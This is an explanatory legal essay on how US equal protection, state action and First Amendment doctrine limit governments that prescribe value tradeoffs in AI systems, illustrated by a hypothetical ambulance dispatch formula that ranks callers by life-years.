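# Constitutional limits on governments setting value tradeoffs inside AI systems

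## What it means for a government to set a value tradeoff in an AI system

Some AI systems have to rank people. If an ambulance service has one free vehicle and two urgent calls, software that recommends who goes first must contain a rule for choosing. A value tradeoff is a rule or weight of this kind, which decides whose interests give way when a system cannot serve everyone. Every ranking system has one, and even "first come, first served" favors people who can reach a phone quickly.

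A private company usually picks the rule. Constitutions restrain governments far more than companies, so a ranking that a vendor could lawfully adopt on its own may become unlawful once a legislature prescribes it. In the United States, where litigation over AI is furthest along, the two most important guarantees are equal protection, which limits how government may sort people, and the First Amendment, which limits how far government may dictate what a private company expresses.

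### Law, purchase and pressure

A legislature can bind private developers directly, as Colorado's did in 2024 with the Colorado AI Act, which required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in high-risk systems. The act required this result without setting a formula, so each company had to adjust its own system to achieve it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued before the act took effect, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department argued that Colorado had itself violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

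Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. The new statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It keeps requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Those duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays them. They concern what a company must disclose about a ranking much more than how the ranking comes out.

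Officials can also get the tradeoff they want through procurement, meaning government purchasing and its terms. President Trump did this in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but that it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Agencies may buy only large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of data to generate text) that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order sets a priority rule under which, for example, historical accuracy outranks varied representation. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in the pictures it produced.

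In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, turned the principles into contract terms. He gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and told them to treat the relevant terms as material to payment, so that an agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.

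The wording softened when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued its own clause in autumn 2026. The reporter K. Sophie Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19 and overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. A state could do the same for ambulances without a statute, by specifying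 in the tender how the software must score callers.

Officials can also press a company to change its model when no statute or contract requires the change. Some scholars call this "jawboning", a term the Congressional Research Service applies to informal pressure by regulators, members of Congress or executive officials. Officials may lawfully persuade a company but not coerce it, and courts distinguish the two partly by asking whether the listener perceived a threat and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. In the leading case, the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pushing insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that an official may not do indirectly what the Constitution bars her from doing directly, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts.

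A government can go from choosing what it buys to pressuring the seller, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Vought's memo exempts national security systems, and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) set its own rule for them. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Defense Department AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most of this but refused to lift its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the limits. When Anthropic still refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from any business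 with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The courts have split over the consequences. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the department may choose any AI vendor, but that these penalties were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That 2–1 decision concerned a separate designation with a different legal basis, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A government may clearly decline to buy from a company, but how severely it may penalize one that refuses to sell on its terms is still in dispute.

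The Constitution overrides every statute, federal statutes override the rules that agencies make under them, and valid federal statutes and rules override conflicting state law. Agency policies rank below rules. GSA issued its clause as a "class deviation", a standing departure from its own regulations, and the clause remains policy until the agency withdraws it or takes it through formal rulemaking. The California court tested Hegseth's designation against the statute he had invoked and against the First and Fifth Amendments, and found that it violated all three. A legislature therefore cannot authorize a ranking of values that the Constitution forbids, but it can prohibit one that the Constitution would allow.

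### The dispatch example

Suppose a state requires ambulance software to rank callers by expected life-years saved. The law is hypothetical, and its formula is short:

score = gain in survival chance × remaining life expectancy

The gain is how much a caller's chance of surviving rises if the ambulance comes now instead of going to someone else first. A caller's score is the gain multiplied by the years they have left. A 70-year-old with a gain of 0.30 and 15 years left scores 4.5, and a 40-year-old with a gain of 0.15 and 38 years left scores 5.7. The ambulance goes to the 40-year-old first, although this adds only half as much to their chance of surviving as it would to the 70-year-old's.

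Those life expectancies are round figures for illustration. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), the latest official US table, gives an average of 16.0 more years at age 70 and 41.0 at age 40. With these figures, the scores become 4.8 and 6.15, and the order stays the same.

Over 100 such choices, sending the ambulance to the 70-year-old would save about 30 people, who would live another 480 years in total. Sending it to the 40-year-old would save about 15 people, who would live another 615 years in total. Under the state's formula, the ambulance goes to the 40-year-old, which results in about 15 more deaths but 135 more years of life. A 70-year-old generally needs about 2.6 times the gain of a 40-year-old to get equal priority, so this one would need a gain above 0.38 to get the ambulance.

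A legislature could write the rule in five ways, and the differences between them matter a great deal in constitutional law.

Under the age-only rule, the software looks up each caller's age in a single table for the whole population. It uses no other personal trait, so a 70-year-old marathon runner gets the same 16.0 years as a 70-year-old with heart failure.

Under a sex-table rule, the software uses separate life-expectancy tables for men and women. At 70, a man has 14.9 years left on average and a woman has 16.9. If each has a gain of 0.30, the man scores 4.47 and the woman scores 5.07, so the woman goes first. The man would need a gain of 0.34 to tie with her.

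A race-table rule does the same with race and ethnicity. With the gain held at 0.30, a 70-year-old scores 4.53 if Black, 4.74 if White, 4.89 if American Indian or Alaska Native, 5.34 if Hispanic and 5.82 if Asian. The Hispanic, Asian and American Indian scores are less certain because Arias and colleagues had no reliable Medicare data for those populations and estimated their old-age death rates with a statistical model. The order also shifts with age. American Indian callers have the fewest years left of any group at 40, but more than White callers at 70, and by 80 Black callers have slightly more than White callers (9.4 years against 9.2).

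A survival-only rule drops life expectancy and ranks callers only by their gain in survival probability, which the software estimates from symptoms and travel time. The rule reverses the order, so the 70-year-old, whose gain is 0.30, goes ahead of the 40-year-old, whose gain is 0.15. The software uses no protected trait, and callers with equal gains tie whatever their age, sex or race.

The last version replaces the tables with a learned model. A vendor trains it on past calls to predict how many years each caller will live, using inputs that include postcodes, prescriptions and earlier emergency calls but not age, sex or race. Suppose it predicts 15.1 more years for a 70-year-old in a mostly Black postcode and 15.8 for another 70-year-old with the same gain in a mostly White postcode. Their scores are 4.53 and 4.74, the same as those for Black and White callers under the race-table rule.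 The postcode has become a proxy for race, which means it stands in for a trait the system does not receive. The proxy is imperfect, since a White caller in the mostly Black postcode also gets the lower score.

### Equal protection, classifications and unequal effects

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause forbids any state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". Kelso and Kelso point out in their textbook chapter, *The Equal Protection Clause*, that by its terms the clause binds only states, including their cities and counties. It therefore covers a county ambulance service, but usually not a private ambulance company that picks its own formula, unless a court attributes the company's conduct to the state.

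The clause does not mention the federal government. *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954) concerned segregated schools in Washington, D.C., which is not a state. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which does bind the federal government, also rules out such discrimination. Lawyers call this "reverse incorporation". If Congress or a federal agency wrote the dispatch formula, the challenge would rest on the Fifth Amendment, and a court would ask much the same questions.

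Nearly every law treats some people differently from others, and equal protection requires the government to justify the difference. According to the teaching text *Equal Protection*, a court first identifies the classification, meaning who receives different treatment and because of what trait, and only then selects the test. Lawyers call a rule facially neutral when it neither mentions nor uses a protected trait. Such a rule can still affect groups unequally, but the unequal effect seldom violates the Equal Protection Clause without proof that officials intended it.

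A rule that classifies people by one trait can also affect groups defined by another trait unequally. The age-only rule classifies by age, but if it gives the very old low scores, more women than men will get them, because more women live that long. At 2024 death rates, 50,535 of every 100,000 girls would live to 85, compared with 37,049 of every 100,000 boys. The sex-table rule favors women, because they have more years left than men at every age in the national table. A woman of 85 might well prefer that rule, but it is the one a court would treat as a sex classification.

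Which test applies depends on the trait, and the test settles who has to persuade the court.

| Trait the rule uses | Test | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict scrutiny: a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means | The government |
| Sex | Intermediate scrutiny: an important objective, substantially related means and an exceedingly persuasive justification | The government |
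| Age | Rational-basis review: any legitimate purpose, rationally served | The challenger |

Courts also apply a stricter test when a law burdens a fundamental right, but American courts have generally not recognized a constitutional right to an ambulance, so the test in the dispatch example depends on the trait the rule uses. Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the wording of the test. A 70-year-old who sues over the age-only rule has to show that no legitimate purpose could rationally support it, which is difficult because the state can easily point to saving more years of life. If a 70-year-old man sues over the sex-table rule, the state has to explain why his sex should lower his score by 0.6 points. The survival-only rule doesn't classify by age, sex or race, so a challenger has to argue from its effects. The learned model is harder to place because it uses postcodes.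 If that counts as sorting by race, the state faces strict scrutiny, and if it doesn't, the challenger has to prove that officials intended the disparity.

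## When private code counts as government action

Those tests apply only to government, but in the dispatch example a vendor writes the code and a private ambulance company may run it. A caller who objects to a score must therefore show that government is responsible for it, a requirement lawyers call "state action".

The caller can sue the officials who enforce the statute and ask a court to strike it down. The caller can also sue the vendor, on the theory that a company carrying out the state's formula acts as part of the state. The suit against the officials easily meets the state action requirement, but the suit against the vendor often doesn't, even though the vendor's code produced the score.

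### Challenging the law

A law is government action even if private people do everything it requires. A Louisville ordinance prohibited Black people from moving onto mostly white blocks and white people from moving onto mostly Black ones. Charles Buchanan, who was white, had agreed to sell a lot to William Warley, who was Black, but Warley refused to pay because the ordinance barred him from living there. In *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance for interfering with the right to sell property, and it did not need to decide whether either man was acting for the city.

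Greenville, South Carolina, prohibited restaurants from serving Black and white customers at the same counter. In August 1960, ten Black students sat at the Kress department store's lunch counter. The manager closed the counter and told everyone to leave, the police arrested the students when they stayed, and a city court convicted them of trespass. South Carolina's lawyers argued that the manager would have excluded the students anyway. In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that this made no difference, because the city had commanded the result and so removed the decision "from the sphere of private choice".

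Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that the convictions had to be reversed, but he thought Warren's rule too rigid. He considered whether the ordinance had influenced the manager a question of fact, and he would have placed a heavy burden on the state to prove it had not. The difference could matter to the dispatch law, because some vendors might well rank callers by life-years even if no statute required it. Proving that would not help the state under Warren's rule, but under Harlan's it might allow the state to escape responsibility for a particular vendor's ranking.

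Harlan pointed to *Truax v. Raich* (1915), in which a state had capped the number of foreigners a business could employ, and an employer dismissed a worker solely because it feared the penalties. The Court held the state responsible for the dismissal.

In *Adickes v. S. H. Kress & Co.* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court called it "clear beyond dispute" that a law requiring private people to refuse service because of race would violate the Fourteenth Amendment, and said a court could forbid its enforcement. The race-table rule would be government action for the same reason, and so would the age-only rule. After proving state action, the caller would still have to win under the test for each trait.

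A state can also become responsible for a discriminatory rule that it did not write. In *Moose Lodge No. 107 v. Irvis* (1972), a private club in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, refused to serve a member's Black guest. The guest argued that the club's state liquor license made the refusal state action. The Supreme Court disagreed, since the state also supplies police protection, water and electricity, and treating every such benefit as state involvement would erase the distinction between public and private conduct. But a liquor board regulation, which did not mention race, required each licensed club to obey its own bylaws. When those bylaws excluded Black guests, the regulation put the state's penalties behind the exclusion, and the Court ordered the board to stop enforcing it to that extent.

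That half of the decision matters for AI because a legislature may prefer to regulate software without choosing the formula. Suppose a state required every ambulance vendor to publish and follow its scoring policy. The law would be facially neutral and would raise no equal protection problem for most vendors. But if one vendor's policy used race-based tables, the state would be enforcing a racial ranking that a private company invented.

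The closest modern precedent for a mandate on private selection is a pair of California laws on the makeup of corporate boards. Senate Bill 826, passed in 2018, required public companies with headquarters in the state to have at least one woman director by the end of 2019, and boards of six or more to have three by the end of 2021. Assembly Bill 979, passed in 2020, set similar minimums for directors who were from listed racial and ethnic groups or were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. The state set the rules and fines of $100,000 to $300,000, but private shareholders would elect all the directors.

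In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the state conceded that its 2020 law classified people by race. It argued that the law remedied past discrimination, that every candidate still had to compete, and that a board could add seats without removing any sitting director. The judge held that the law was a racial quota, and therefore invalid on its face, because it reserved a fixed number of seats for certain groups. He did not apply strict scrutiny. The race-table rule reserves no ambulances for anyone, so a court would probably not call it a quota, and the state would have to defend it under strict scrutiny. Having a private vendor calculate the scores would not help the state, just as private board elections did not help California.

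### Suing the company

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, does little for a caller who waited too long for an ambulance last year. That caller wants damages, and the vendor is an obvious defendant. The usual route is Section 1983, a federal statute that began as part of the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871. It lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights "under color of" state law. The question is when a private company acts under color of state law.

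Compulsion looks like the easiest argument for government action. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), Medicaid patients in New York challenged private nursing homes' decisions to move them to cheaper care without notice or a hearing. The state paid for the patients' care and regulated the homes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave such "significant encouragement" that the law must treat the choice as the state's. New York's forms structured the assessment, but doctors judged what care each patient needed, so the state was not responsible. A state checklist that let vendors set their own weights would resemble New York's forms. Under the life-years formula, the vendor has nothing to judge, so a caller could easily show compulsion.

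The defendants in *Blum* were state officials, however. A ruling that the state must answer for what a company did is no guarantee that the company must answer for what the state ordered. The Court separated these points in *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.* (1982), which it decided on the same day. A Virginia oil supplier, trying to collect a debt, had used a state procedure under which a court clerk issued a writ and a sheriff executed it against the debtor's property. The Court required two things:

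- The harm must come from a right that the state created, a rule that it imposed, or a person for whom it is responsible.
- The defendant must be someone whom a court can fairly call a state actor, such as an official, or a private party who acted together with officials or had significant help from them.

Edmondson Oil met both conditions, because it had enlisted the clerk and the sheriff. The dispatch vendor meets the first, since the state imposed the formula. It may well fail the second if all it did was read the statute and write compliant code.

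A company can also become a state actor by performing a public function, but only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function. Running elections and governing a company town both qualify. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court held 5–4 that running a city's public-access television channels does not. Ambulance service is unlikely to qualify, because hospitals, volunteers and private firms have long provided it. In *Groman v. Township of Manalapan* (1995), a federal appeals court held that a volunteer first-aid squad was not a state actor, although it received town money and answered calls from the police.

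Joint action is a more promising argument for the caller because it depends on how closely the vendor and the government actually work together. In *Moose Lodge*, the Court contrasted the facts with those of an earlier case, in which it had treated a Delaware public authority and a restaurant in its parking garage as joint participants in the restaurant's refusal to serve Black customers. The authority built and maintained the premises, depended on the rent and, by the restaurant's own account, shared in profits that discrimination made possible. A vendor that sells a county a finished product and leaves is far from that relationship, but one whose engineers sit with county staff, retrain the model on county calls and decide with the staff which errors to fix is much closer.

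A law that allows a practice without requiring it seldom makes the practice government action. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and authorized tests after lesser incidents. The Court treated even the optional tests as government action because the regulators had overridden conflicting state laws and union contracts, had made clear that they wanted the tests and a share of the results, and had left workers no freedom to refuse. It then held the tests reasonable. A state that simply allowed vendors to consider life expectancy would not be responsible for their scores, but it might be if it also overrode county rules against the practice and demanded the resulting data.

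Courts usually don't treat a private firm's conduct as state action merely because the government supervises the firm. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a heavily regulated electric utility cut off a customer without adequate notice, under terms it had filed with a state commission. The Court found no state action, even assuming that the utility was a monopoly, because the commission had let the terms stand but had not ordered them. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school that got nearly all its budget from public money dismissed several employees. The Court held that the dismissals were private because no public rule dictated them. According to the encyclopedia article *Blum v. Yaretsky*, this ruling and *Blum* ended two decades of speculation about whether a large subsidy could be enough to establish state action.

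*Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999) is the hardest case for the caller, because the government had dictated the decision. A hospital refused to hire a man who, for religious reasons, would not give his Social Security number, which federal law required employers to collect. He sued the hospital as if it were the government. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim. It reasoned that when the government compels a result, the government is normally responsible, and a private defendant must have done more than obey to be treated as the government.

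*Adickes* supports the opposite conclusion. Its plaintiff, a white teacher, had gone into a Kress store in Mississippi with Black students, and the store refused to serve her. The Supreme Court wrote that a private person who knowingly discriminates by race under a state-enforced custom acts under color of law and can be sued under Section 1983. In *Peterson*, Harlan had called a similar prospect "incongruous," reasoning that a segregation ordinance no more made Kress the state's agent than any other law restricting its business did. *Adickes* also involved an allegation that the store had conspired with the police, which makes it easier to reconcile with *Sutton*. On these precedents, a vendor that knowingly programs the race-table rule faces a real risk of liability, while one that programs the age-only rule probably doesn't.

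### Should AI vendors count as state actors?

*AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) proposes that courts hold vendors constitutionally liable when governments use the vendors' systems to make decisions about people.

Crawford and Schultz begin with *West v. Atkins* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that a private doctor working under contract in a North Carolina prison clinic was a state actor when he treated inmates. The state owed its prisoners medical care and could not shed that duty by hiring someone else to provide it. Crawford and Schultz infer that constitutional duties still apply when a government outsources a function, and that what matters is whether the person affected can get the service elsewhere. A prisoner cannot choose another doctor, even if many practice outside the prison.

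They then argue that an AI vendor resembles the doctor more than the company that sells the clinic its scalpels. Unlike a word processor, which does not influence who receives benefits, a system that scores applicants supplies the "core logic" of the decision, often because its makers designed it to approximate what an official would have decided. On this view, the vendor exercises judgment on the state's behalf.

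They maintain that the existing tests can cover such companies. Officials often supply the data and specifications, which points to compulsion, and build and test the system alongside the vendor, which points to joint action. A federal judge in Michigan accepted much of this reasoning in 2018 when he let claims proceed against companies that had worked on the state's unemployment-fraud software.

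A suit against the government alone isn't enough. Crawford and Schultz found that agencies often could not explain how their own systems worked, let alone repair them. A court can order an agency to stop using a program, but it cannot order a vendor outside the lawsuit to fix the program, and the vendor can sell it to other states. Making the vendor a defendant would also let a judge address its trade secrecy claims directly.

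The argument for treating private code as government action is weak where it relies on public function. The claim is that software for evaluating teachers performs a traditional public function because it assesses public employees, but private employers also assess their staff. *Halleck* requires a function that government has performed exclusively, and the majority did not adopt the idea that exclusivity depends on whether the plaintiff has alternatives. A 911 caller, much like a prisoner, has no alternative provider, but the electricity customer in *Jackson* had none either and still lost.

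Human discretion also weakens the argument that a vendor is a state actor. Crawford and Schultz concede that their case is less secure for criminal risk scores, because a judge still decides the sentence. A vendor would make the same argument if dispatchers could override the ambulance software. Crawford and Schultz also consider the objection that a government can simply demand a repair or change vendors. They reply that the Court in *West* worried about states escaping their duties through contractors, and that personal liability gives the contractor its own reason to be careful. That seems right, but they accept that constitutional liability is less necessary where regulators or injured people can already pursue vendors under other laws.

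In the dispatch example, the proposal fits some versions of the rule much better than others. When the state prescribes the formula, it has supplied the core logic, and the vendor has done little it could be blamed for. With the learned model, the vendor chose the postcodes, the training data and the target, while the county may know only that the software sends ambulances. The argument for compulsion is weakest here, where the vendor is most responsible, so a caller would have to rely on joint action.

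Crawford and Schultz also exempted general-purpose AI from their proposal. That was a minor qualification in 2019, but governments now buy general-purpose language models in bulk, and a county could paste the life-years formula into the instructions it gives one. By their reasoning, the county, rather than the model's maker, would then have supplied the logic. Their 2019 article does not settle whether companies that adapt a general model for ambulance dispatch should be treated like the model's maker or like the vendor of a purpose-built scoring system.

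### Informal pressure

In the 1950s, Rhode Island used a commission on youth morality to put informal pressure on book distributors. The commission could not prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor withdrew the books, and the publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, even though distributors were legally free to ignore the notices.

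The Court applied the same principle in the NRA's case. According to the complaint, the regulator, Maria Vullo, told Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cut its ties with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described coercion. They considered her power over the insurers as well as her words, because a request puts more pressure on a company when it comes from an official who can fine it.

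In sit-in cases from the same period as *Bantam*, the Court applied equal protection to informal pressure. New Orleans had no segregation ordinance for restaurants, but its mayor and police superintendent announced publicly that they would not permit sit-ins. In *Lombard v. Louisiana* (1963), the Court overturned the protesters' trespass convictions, as it had in *Peterson*. Harlan objected that a restaurant that served the protesters would have faced no penalty. A year later, in *Robinson v. Florida*, the Court held that health rules requiring separate rest rooms for each race involved the state deeply enough to violate equal protection, even though they only discouraged mixed service. In both cases the state itself had prosecuted the protesters, so they didn't have to trace their injury through a private company's decision.

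In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. Delfino (2024) notes in *Silencing the Administrative State* that the court relied on only one of the state action tests, the one from *Blum*, which asks whether officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had gone too far, because the plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had begun removing such posts before most of their contacts with the officials and had their own reasons to remove them.

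The White House's latest agreement with AI companies falls between a request and a rule. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). None of these commitments covers how a model ranks people, so nobody could yet use them to attribute a ranking to the government.

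But suppose an official asked the same companies to have their models rank patients by life-years, and they agreed. Whether the request was coercive would depend on what the official could do to a company that refused and whether the company had reason to expect retaliation. The companies have seen the Pentagon penalize Anthropic for refusing its terms, which would help show that a polite request carried a threat. Signing a voluntary agreement is weak evidence either way, because people sign such agreements both willingly and under pressure.

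As in *Murthy*, a patient would still have difficulty showing that the government caused the company's decision. If the company had ranked patients by survival alone for years and switched to life-years a week after the request, the timing would be good evidence. If it already used life-years, or was moving that way to please hospitals, the patient would probably lose. Informal pressure can be harder to challenge than a statute that demands the same thing, because officials who apply pressure privately leave less evidence.

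### Who can sue and what a court can order

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Moose Lodge*, the guest could challenge the rule about guests but not the rule about members, because he had never tried to join. A 70-year-old man could likewise challenge the sex-table rule because it lowers his score, but an 85-year-old woman could not, because it raises hers.

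Callers seeking an injunction must also show that they are likely to be harmed in the future, which is difficult because emergencies are hard to predict. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages, but he could not get an order against future chokeholds without showing that he was likely to be choked again. Scoring under a dispatch statute is more predictable than a police officer's conduct because it applies to every call, but a healthy 70-year-old may not call for years. Someone with heart failure who needs an ambulance several times a year would have a much better case. An association with many such members could sue for them, as the Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment did for its members in California.

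The vendor can usually sue as well, because a company that a law directly regulates ordinarily has standing. The Ninth Circuit also treats being made to discriminate as an injury. In 1997 it let a contractor challenge a California rule on subcontracting to firms owned by women and minorities, even though the rule did not discriminate against the contractor. In 2021 it extended this to a shareholder, Creighton Meland, who objected to voting for directors by sex. California argued that its fines fell on the company, but the judges held that the law could work only by influencing how shareholders voted, and that a law which "requires or encourages" a person to discriminate by sex injures that person (*Meland v. Weber*, FindLaw). The same reasoning might cover a dispatcher who has to send ambulances in order of score, at least under the race-table and sex-table rules.

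State courts can be more generous about who may sue. Courts first struck down both of California's board diversity laws in suits by taxpayers who objected to the state spending money on them, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *California's Underrepresented Communities Board Diversity Law Struck Down*. In the case about women directors, the judge ruled that the law violated the state constitution and barred the use of public money to carry it out, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Court Rules Against California's Mandated Board Diversity for Second Time*.

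If the caller or the vendor wins, the court will normally declare the rule invalid and forbid officials to enforce it. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal injunction can generally go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, so if a single caller wins, the formula might still apply to everyone else. If the statute has several parts, the court must also consider severance, meaning whether the rest can survive without the unconstitutional part. California asked the federal judge to cut particular groups out of its 2020 board law. He refused, partly because the statute had no severability clause and he doubted that the legislature would have passed what remained. A court could strike down all of a dispatch law that combined survival chances with sex tables unless the legislature had planned for severance.

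Damages are harder to get. A caller cannot recover them from the state itself under Section 1983. Individual officials can plead qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Vullo won on that ground in 2025, after the NRA had won at the Supreme Court. A county is more exposed to damages if its own policy caused the harm.

Private defendants may have a defense too. *Adickes* left open what relief a plaintiff could get from a company that had followed a state-enforced custom, but later litigation over union fees offers some guidance. Unions collected compulsory fees from public employees under state laws until the Supreme Court forbade the practice in 2018. When workers sued for refunds, several federal appeals courts held that the unions did not have to pay because they had relied in good faith on laws that were valid at the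 time. A dispatch vendor would make the same argument. It would be more convincing for the age-only rule than for the race tables, because any lawyer could have warned the vendor about the tables.

Striking down the statute does not require the vendor to change its software. After *Moose Lodge*, the liquor board could no longer make the club follow its racist bylaws, but the Constitution did not stop the club from following them voluntarily. Likewise, a private ambulance company could keep the life-years formula after the state lost the power to require it, unless another law, such as a civil-rights statute, prohibited the formula.

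## What counts as sorting people by a trait inside a model

A caller who has traced an ambulance score to the state must next show what kind of rule produced it, because that largely determines who has to persuade the court. Judges can often tell from a statute's words whether it sorts people by a trait, but software may have no such wording. A trait can enter a score as an input, through a separate cut-off for each group, or through a written instruction. It can also shape the training of a model that never receives it as an input, enter through a proxy, or influence a language model's answers without anyone asking for it.

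### Changing one thing at a time

The natural starting point is a counterfactual test, which means running the software twice for the same caller and changing only the trait. If the result changes, the trait made the difference. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), when it held that employers who fire workers for being gay or transgender violate Title VII, the federal statute against job discrimination.

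The test easily detects a trait that the software uses as an input. Under the age-only rule, changing a caller's age from 70 to 40 while keeping the gain in survival chance at 0.30 raises the score from 4.80 to 12.30. Replacing "man" with "woman" under the sex-table rule, or "Black" with "White" under the race-table rule, also changes a 70-year-old's score. None of these changes affects the score under the survival-only rule.

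Giving a trait even a small weight counts as sorting people by it. An ambulance dispatch formula that gave White callers an extra hundredth of a point would still treat race as a reason to send help sooner. In its 2023 ruling on Harvard's admissions, the Supreme Court refused to let universities use race even as one "plus" among many factors.

Cut-offs can sort people by a trait even when scores do not. Suppose ten Black and ten White people call for an ambulance, and the county has ten. With a common cut-off of 5.0, four Black callers and six White callers get one. To send five to each group, the county lowers the cut-off to 4.8 for Black callers and raises it to 5.2 for White callers. A White caller who scores 5.1 then waits, while a Black caller who scores 4.9 gets an ambulance. Changing the White caller's race would leave the score at 5.1 but bring an ambulance, so the test has to compare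 decisions as well as scores. The separate cut-offs classify by race, but the common cut-off does not, even though it gives the two groups unequal shares.

A county could also build a separate model for each group. Suppose nausea is a much better sign of a heart attack in women than in men, so the software adds 0.12 to a woman's estimated gain for nausea and only 0.04 to a man's. Changing the sex of a caller with nausea changes the score, so under the test the software classifies by sex. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the law is less of a barrier to such designs than many engineers assume. She distinguishes between setting a different threshold for each group and using different "tracks", in which the trait only determines how the software uses other information. She thinks a track can classify people by race without amounting to disparate treatment, the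 legal term for treating someone differently because of a trait. Her distinction makes sense in medicine, where a single set of weights might misjudge both sexes. But a man with nausea could fairly object that he would have been sent the ambulance if he were a woman, and the Supreme Court has not adopted her distinction for algorithms.

When officials write an instruction for a language model, such as "prefer the younger person", the classification is explicit. A court would not need to run the model to find it, and running it might mislead the court, because the model could fail to follow the instruction on some calls even though the state's rule still sorts by age. By contrast, an instruction to disregard the caller's race mentions race but does not require different treatment.

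### When a rule mentions a trait

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) is the leading recent decision on whether a law that mentions a trait also classifies by it. Tennessee had banned doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity does not match their sex. Doctors could still prescribe the same drugs to minors for other conditions, such as early puberty. The statute defined the banned treatment by reference to sex, so the challengers argued that it classified by sex.

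Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that "mere reference to sex" does not trigger a stricter test. He found that the law's application depended only on age and the medical use of the drug, not on sex. The Court therefore applied rational-basis review and upheld the law.

The justices disagreed about what to hold fixed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, imagined a girl whose doctor may prescribe drugs to suppress unwanted facial hair. The law would forbid the same drugs for a boy with the same wish. Roberts replied that her example changes the diagnosis along with the sex. The girl's diagnosis might be hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth), while the boy's might be gender dysphoria, which the law excludes, or early puberty, which it allows. If the diagnosis stays fixed, he wrote, sex makes no difference. He contrasted this with a gay man whose employer fires him for being attracted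 to men. Changing that man's sex automatically makes him a straight woman, whom the employer would keep.

A state should not be able to defend its sex-table dispatch rule by saying that the rule ranks people by life expectancy, which is lower for men. The software looks up life expectancy by sex, so changing a caller's sex automatically changes the number. The same reasoning would help a state that uses the learned model, because changing a caller's race does not automatically change the caller's postcode.

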